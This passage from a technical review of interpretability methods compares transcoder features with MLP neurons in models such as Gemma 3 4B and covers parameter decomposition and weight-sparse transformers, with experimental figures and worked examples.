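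A perfect match may not be desirable, however. Olah argues that superposition blurs the Jacobian. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian contains one large component for the active feature and nine small ones from the neurons' other roles. A good explanation should leave those nine out. The test also covers only small changes around real inputs, so it could miss a feature that correctly predicts what happens when a whole concept appears or disappears. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test such interventions.

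### Retraining with a different random seed

Another way to look for features that belong to the block is to train the dictionary twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for encoders and once for decoders. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cos similarities were at least 0.7.

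Two training runs of an SAE on Pythia 160M shared only 42% of their features, and two runs of a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. SAEs with TopK encoders were less stable across runs than those with ReLU. Features found in only one run often had good descriptions. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its cosine similarity to the closest feature in the other run was about 0.1.

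Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar test to TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features.

| Features in dictionary | Shared between seeds | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

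About 90% of neuron features reappeared at every size. The dictionary grew about thirtyfold, but the number of shared features only doubled. Fewer than half of the 22,000 shared features match a neuron, so the similarity Shabalin and Piotrowski note between that total and the block's 20,480 sign-split neurons is misleading.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU transcoders fit much less well with the argument that neuron features are the only stable part of a transcoder. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 were shared between seeds and only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were stable without resembling any single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the strongest evidence against that argument.

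Stability also depends on the amount of training. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2% of its features with the reference, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Even the 5-million-token SAE had nearly the same reconstruction quality as the reference. The TopK transcoders in the table were trained on about 490 million tokens, while Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion for their SAE on Pythia. Longer training might increase the number of stable features in a dictionary of a million.

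A feature can be unstable across training runs without being noise. Suppose one run learns four features along the axes of a four-dimensional space. Another run could learn (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.5, but both sets span the same space.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream and found that features that almost never reappeared in other runs still together occupied much the same subspace in each run. Removing these unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to compensate for their lower firing rate. If transcoders behave the same way, their unstable features may reflect real structure that individual directions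 fail to identify.

### Features that stay near their starting point

Dictionary training starts from random encoder directions. In 2,560 dimensions, a direction determined entirely by the data would be almost orthogonal to its starting direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two directions in two TopK transcoders with 262,000 features. The median cosine was close to zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the other features. Many of the other features were above 0.8, which means that more than 64% of the encoder's squared length still lay along the random starting direction.

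Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs often train in this "lazy" way, reducing the loss by slightly adjusting random directions. In their experiments, the loss levelled off early while the decoder directions stayed near their starting values.

Rare features could stay close to their starting point because they have too few training examples. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features with very different frequencies. Three of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. Neuron features also fire unusually often, although Shabalin and Piotrowski report that this does not fully account for how far they move from their starting point. A feature that hardly moved may therefore be a poor estimate of a real but rare feature in the data.

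The type of encoder also matters. In a JumpReLU transcoder that started from encoder weights of the same size, most active features rotated far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also changed the initialization, setting each encoder to a randomly chosen sum or difference of some neuron's gate and up vectors, with a little noise, and the decoders to zero. In a transcoder with 256,000 features, the share of encoders with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the share of decoders rose from 12% to 93%. Results were weaker on the stricter test, which requires a feature's encoder and decoder to match the same neuron. In a transcoder with 32 active features, 69% of features still failed it.

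This large change in the encoders had little effect on performance. With 32 active features, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.209 with a neuron start and 0.195 with a random start. KL divergence improved slightly, from 1.29 to 1.16, and the Jacobian cosine rose only from 0.225 to 0.238. The training objective thus leaves many encoder directions largely undetermined. The percentage of neuron features depends on how the transcoder was trained as well as on the block it imitates, and a high percentage does not guarantee a faithful imitation.

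### Counting characters in a line

The case for neuron features would be strongest if a behaviour that researchers first explained with learned features turned out to rest on neurons. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. It reports families of features that track the number of characters in the current line, with each feature most active over a different range. Together the features trace a curve through activation space.

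Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for similar features in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters. In layer 20, they picked the eight features with the cleanest peaks. Seven each peaked at the same character position as a single neuron, and the correlations between the feature's and neuron's activity curves ranged from 0.44 to 0.98. One of the seven resembled its neuron in activity but not in weights.

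The match is less complete outside this selection. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a peak, and only 27 of them were neuron features. The neurons in the middle layers may also play a minor part in the behaviour. Removing them made line-break predictions only slightly less accurate, and the subspace that represents the character count had a stronger causal effect in layers 0 to 5.

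### Adding two numbers

Addition is a better test because Feucht and colleagues had already traced it in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. These neurons write into a 16-dimensional subspace, and their activity repeats across the numbers with periods such as 2, 5 and 10.

Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features of a public transcoder that write most strongly into the same subspace. Of these, 63 had a decoder that closely matched one of the neurons. The researchers then subtracted the features' contributions from the real block's output.

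| Contributions removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 other features | no noticeable change |

The 87 features together capture most of what the neurons contribute. Removing the 63 well-matched features lowers performance by 19 percentage points, while removing all 87 lowers it by 64. The 24 poorly matched features must therefore cover part of the same contribution, though their effect appears only once the well-matched ones are gone. Shabalin and Piotrowski instead regard them as by-products of incomplete training, because removing them alone had no noticeable effect.

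### A feature for "red"

The third case shows what a transcoder can add. When Gemma 3 4B is prompted to translate the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons activate in layer 22, but none represents only that colour. Neuron 5039 fires on "red" and "transparent", neuron 7405 on many colour words, and neuron 10102 on similar-sounding words such as "red", "ted" and "teddy".

One of Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK transcoders has features whose strongest examples contain only "red". They could approximate the decoder of one such feature from four neurons:

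d ≈ 0.68n₅₀₃₉ + 0.38n₇₄₀₅ + 0.15n₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09n₄₁₃₇

Here n stands for a neuron's writing direction. The approximation has a cosine of 0.85 with the decoder, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. The feature seems to combine a neuron for "red" and "transparent" with one for colours, leaving the meaning they share. Researchers hoped dictionaries would separate mixed meanings in this way, but they don't do so reliably. The public Gemma Scope transcoder for the same model used only neuron features here, and one of them was still active on both "red" and "transparent".

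A broader measurement fits the idea that features often pick out part of a neuron's activity. When a transcoder feature fires in layer 22, the neuron closest to its encoder is among the 128 most active neurons about 64% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a transcoder in which every feature belongs to a neuron and can fire only when that neuron is among the most active. Its fraction of variance unexplained was 0.221, only 0.026 higher than for an ordinary transcoder. Features that each cover part of one neuron's activity can therefore reconstruct the output almost as well, but this does not show that ordinary transcoders work that way or that the model uses these subdivisions.

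### Transcoders for mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models have so many neurons that a transcoder may have little to add. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 256 routed experts and a shared expert that runs on every token, each with 512 neurons. That makes 131,584 neurons, or 263,168 after splitting each by sign. A typical transcoder with 262,144 features has slightly too few to match each of these with its own feature.

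Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on layer 26 of this model, but these fell far short of that. With random initialization, 15.8% of the features were neuron features, and these represented only 25.6% of the neurons. Neurons with frequently firing features were the most likely to be represented. Initializing from neuron directions instead raised the share of neuron features to 30.7% and the share of neurons represented to 44.0%.

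The failure to copy neurons does not depend on the transcoder's simpler design. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained new gated blocks to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. A block of the same size recovered 72.6% of the original neurons, and one of half the size recovered 28.2%. A block an eighth of the size still imitated the original fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variance in its output, but recovered only 0.9% of its neurons.

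Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore advise against transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the block has neurons, which in practice rules them out for mixture-of-experts models. Neuron graphs are an alternative. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, eight routed experts run on each token, but across 23 prompts the top two in a layer carried more than half of the routed experts' influence. An analyst might therefore need to examine only a few experts per layer. But the shared expert, whose neurons are mostly polysemantic, accounted for more than half of the total influence in most layers.

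## Decomposing or sparsifying the weight matrices themselves

Researchers can look for simpler structure in the weights themselves instead of fitting a transcoder. One method, parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix of a trained model into simple parts that add up to the original. Another, weight-sparse training, produces a new model in which most weights are zero, so researchers can follow the few that remain.

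### Parts that span many neurons

Parameter decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W = z₁v₁ᵀ + z₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the dot product of its input with v and outputs z scaled by the result. In the up projection, v is a direction in the residual stream and z has one entry per neuron, so one part can feed thousands of neurons. A neuron's row is the special case where z has a single nonzero entry. In the down projection, v is a pattern across neurons and z is the direction the part writes to the residual stream. A neuron's value vector is the special case where v has a single nonzero entry.

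An ungated block with two ReLU neurons whose reading vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1) has an up matrix that can be written as the sum of two parts. The first part adds the first input coordinate to both neurons' pre-activations. The second part adds the second coordinate to the first neuron's pre-activation and subtracts it from the second neuron's. On the input (3, 0), both neurons fire but only the first part contributes. On (2, 2), only the first neuron fires but both parts contribute. Whether neurons or parts give the shorter description therefore depends on which inputs occur.

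Any matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. The standard one, singular value decomposition, depends only on the matrix and never gives more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Parameter decomposition selects parts by their effect on the model's predictions, and it allows more of them because the model may store features in superposition. The parts span multiple neurons, as the eigenvectors of a bilinear block do, but the method does not require a linear gate.

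### Training with masks

Researchers want parts of which any one input needs only a few. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025), used gradients to estimate which parts an input needs. Each part covered every weight in the model, so a hundred parts took a hundred times the model's memory. Stochastic parameter decomposition, later the same year, introduced the rank-one parts and tested them by weakening them at random. Researchers had tried both mainly on toy models until Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model as a whole. One training step works like this:

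1. Run the original model on a text and record its next-token probabilities.
2. Let a separate importance network read the model's activations and give every part an importance c between 0 and 1 at each token position.
3. Multiply each part by a mask m = c + (1 − c)s, where s is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Run the model with the masked matrices and measure the KL divergence from the original probabilities.
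5. Adjust the parts and the importance network to reduce this divergence, with a penalty on the importance values.

A part with c = 1 stays at full strength, while setting a part with c = 0 to any strength from 0 to 1 should not change the prediction.

This is a stricter condition than removing all the unimportant parts together. Suppose one part adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both would seem unimportant in a simple removal test. A mask that removes only one of them changes the score by 5, so the importance network has to mark both as important. The same condition discourages memorisation, because a part created to fit one training text would also be partly active on other texts and make their predictions worse.

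Stochastic decomposition chooses s at random, so its masks rarely include the most harmful combinations. After training with random masks alone, Bushnaq and colleagues could still find masks that made the predictions worse than random. They therefore also trained on adversarial masks, for which an optimiser picks the values of s that do the most damage.

The objective has two more terms. One penalises parts that are used on many inputs, which encourages a part with two unrelated functions to split. The other keeps the remainder small, meaning whatever is left of the original matrix after subtracting the parts. Adding the remainder back makes the sum exactly equal to the original matrix, and the masks treat it as unimportant on every input.

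The method still relies on a second network, the importance network, to determine which parts count as used. This network computes none of the model's outputs. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain.

### The up and down parts of a small language model

The model has four layers, 67 million parameters and ungated GELU blocks with 3,072 neurons each. Its MLP blocks therefore have up and down parts but no gate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the attention matrices. Across all 24 matrices, about 10,000 parts were in use, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance at each token position.

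Using all the parts without the remainder gave a loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. Keeping only the parts with nonzero importance raised the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

Many parts have recognisable roles. One up part in layer 2 (counting from 0) detects verbs in context. In "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", but only 2.9 on the second "like", which is not a verb. In the same layer, six down parts are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but barely respond to colons elsewhere.

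Bushnaq and colleagues tested one of the emoticon parts by replacing the direction it writes with one that promotes "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. This is good evidence for what the part does, but they chose the example because so few parts seemed to handle emoticons. Fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

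Parts can also work together in a circuit. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. An up part in layer 0 responds to "princess" and feeds a down part that is active on women's names and also in some scientific text. Two attention parts carry the result to the position of "lost", where an up part and a down part in layer 2 respond to the verb and promote pronouns.

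A search for the smallest set of parts that predicts "her" on its own returned just these six. They gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the other parts were adversarially masked instead of removed, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 parts. The six parts are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out most of what influences it in the full model.

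The adversarial test may overcount because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, an adversary can add up many tiny disturbances from parts that hardly matter in practice. To limit this, they let the adversary change only parts that were already important somewhere on the prompt.

### How the parts interact at the neurons

The connection from a down part to an up part in a later block has a fixed weight, as do the connections between transcoder features. Within a block, however, the neurons combine the outputs of the up parts before any down part receives the result.

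In the two-neuron example, suppose a down part reads the sum of the two activations. The input (3, 0) gives activations of (3, 3) and a sum of 6. Raising the second input coordinate to 2 gives activations of (5, 1) and the same sum. Raising it to 4 gives (7, 0) and a sum of 7, because ReLU keeps the second activation from going below zero. The effect of one up part therefore depends on what the other contributes.

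With thousands of parts and neurons, such interactions could be impossible to follow. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly each pair of up parts interacts, based on how much the two feed the same neurons and how often both are important at once. Most pairs interacted weakly. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of parts that tend to be important together, or involved a few parts that interact with nearly all the others.

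They describe the measure as crude, and it does not show what the neurons compute. Their circuit diagrams, which use gradients to estimate how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, have the same limitation. A gated block would add another difficulty because each neuron would multiply a sum of gate parts by a sum of up parts, so the effect of each up part would depend on all the gate parts that reach the same neuron.

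### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model and replaced all four MLP blocks at once. At equal sparsity, the decomposed weights preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did. But the researchers had trained the decomposition to match those predictions and the transcoders to match block outputs, which gave the decomposition an advantage similar to the one neurons had in the KL comparison.

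Training transcoders on predictions as well removed the decomposition's clear lead. The transcoders' results then depended heavily on whether they read the original model's residual stream or one that contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table shows how much the model's loss rose with per-layer transcoders and with the decomposition.

| Substitute | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
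|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on a stream with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Transcoders trained on a stream with errors had apparently learned to compensate for them, which the original blocks never have to do. The decomposition was less accurate than the best transcoders were in their own setting, but much more consistent.

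The parts were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features, measured by how well a language model could pick out the one text that did not activate a given unit. This held only when the test ignored importance values below 0.1.

Parameter decomposition also seems to avoid feature splitting. With eight times as many parts available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by this test's count, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

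However, the parts were less reproducible than transcoders trained on block outputs. Between runs with different random seeds, the average cosine between a part's vectors and their closest match was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for the transcoders. So a set of parts can add up to the true weights without being the only correct set.

Parameter decomposition applies to ordinary trained models, so its results don't depend on an unusual architecture. But this model is about 120 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and has no gate projections. We don't know whether the method would give equally readable parts for a large SwiGLU model.

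### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. (The *Sparse Transformer* model used to test transcoders instead limits how many neurons are active.)

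The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other unit fixed at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting its nonzero weights. On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error.

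The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron signals that an opening quotation mark is present, and another signals which kind it is. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The two neurons and the two attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, so an analyst could plausibly find this circuit without knowing the task.

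Other circuits are harder to isolate. The six main channels in the circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

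### Are the small circuits faithful?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results but argued that the circuits do not reflect the model's "true computations". The dispute is about what the search for small circuits leaves out, not whether the connections are real, since they are the model's own weights.

The search may select a shortcut that the full model does not rely on, because it rewards a circuit for solving the task with few units, not for matching the full model. In the "princess" example, a similar search found six parts, while the adversarial search found 150. Bushnaq and colleagues expect this problem wherever researchers select units with masks but do not test adversarial masks. Gao and colleagues also say that fixing units at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

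Removing only a circuit's units from the full model severely damages performance on the circuit's task, so the model depends on at least some of them. The bracket circuit measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. This led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model does fail to close nested lists correctly when they are long. This result supports the averaging mechanism, but it does not show that the circuit includes everything else the model uses for the task.

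### Describing one weight at a time

Researchers can test each weight in an otherwise intact model instead of searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single MLP weights and recorded where the predictions changed. They then used a language model to propose rules for when each weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark".

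To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.002, it recovers 80% of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, it recovers 10%. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%, so this one passes. A rule that applies to more than half of all positions fails automatically.

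The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column counts only rules that passed reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Original text (%) | Reliable on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
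| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they share an architecture and training data. Sparsity raised the share of reliably described weights about sixfold, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still had no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and removing one weight at a time can miss weights that compensate for each other.

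For dense models, these results confirm that single weights are poor units of explanation. They don't show that dense models contain the same circuits as sparse ones. The bracket example is weak evidence that they do, since dense models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, but long lists might be difficult for other reasons.

Gao and colleagues looked for a more direct link by training a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense model, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model predict a colon after "return True" as it would after "while True", had a weaker effect.

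These two hand-picked edits suggest that the dense model uses related directions, but they aren't evidence that it computes them through the same connections. The bridges work like sparse autoencoders whose features are the sparse model's activations, so this approach again explains the dense model through a trained substitute. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this way. They suggest instead training bridged sparse models on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception or refusal.
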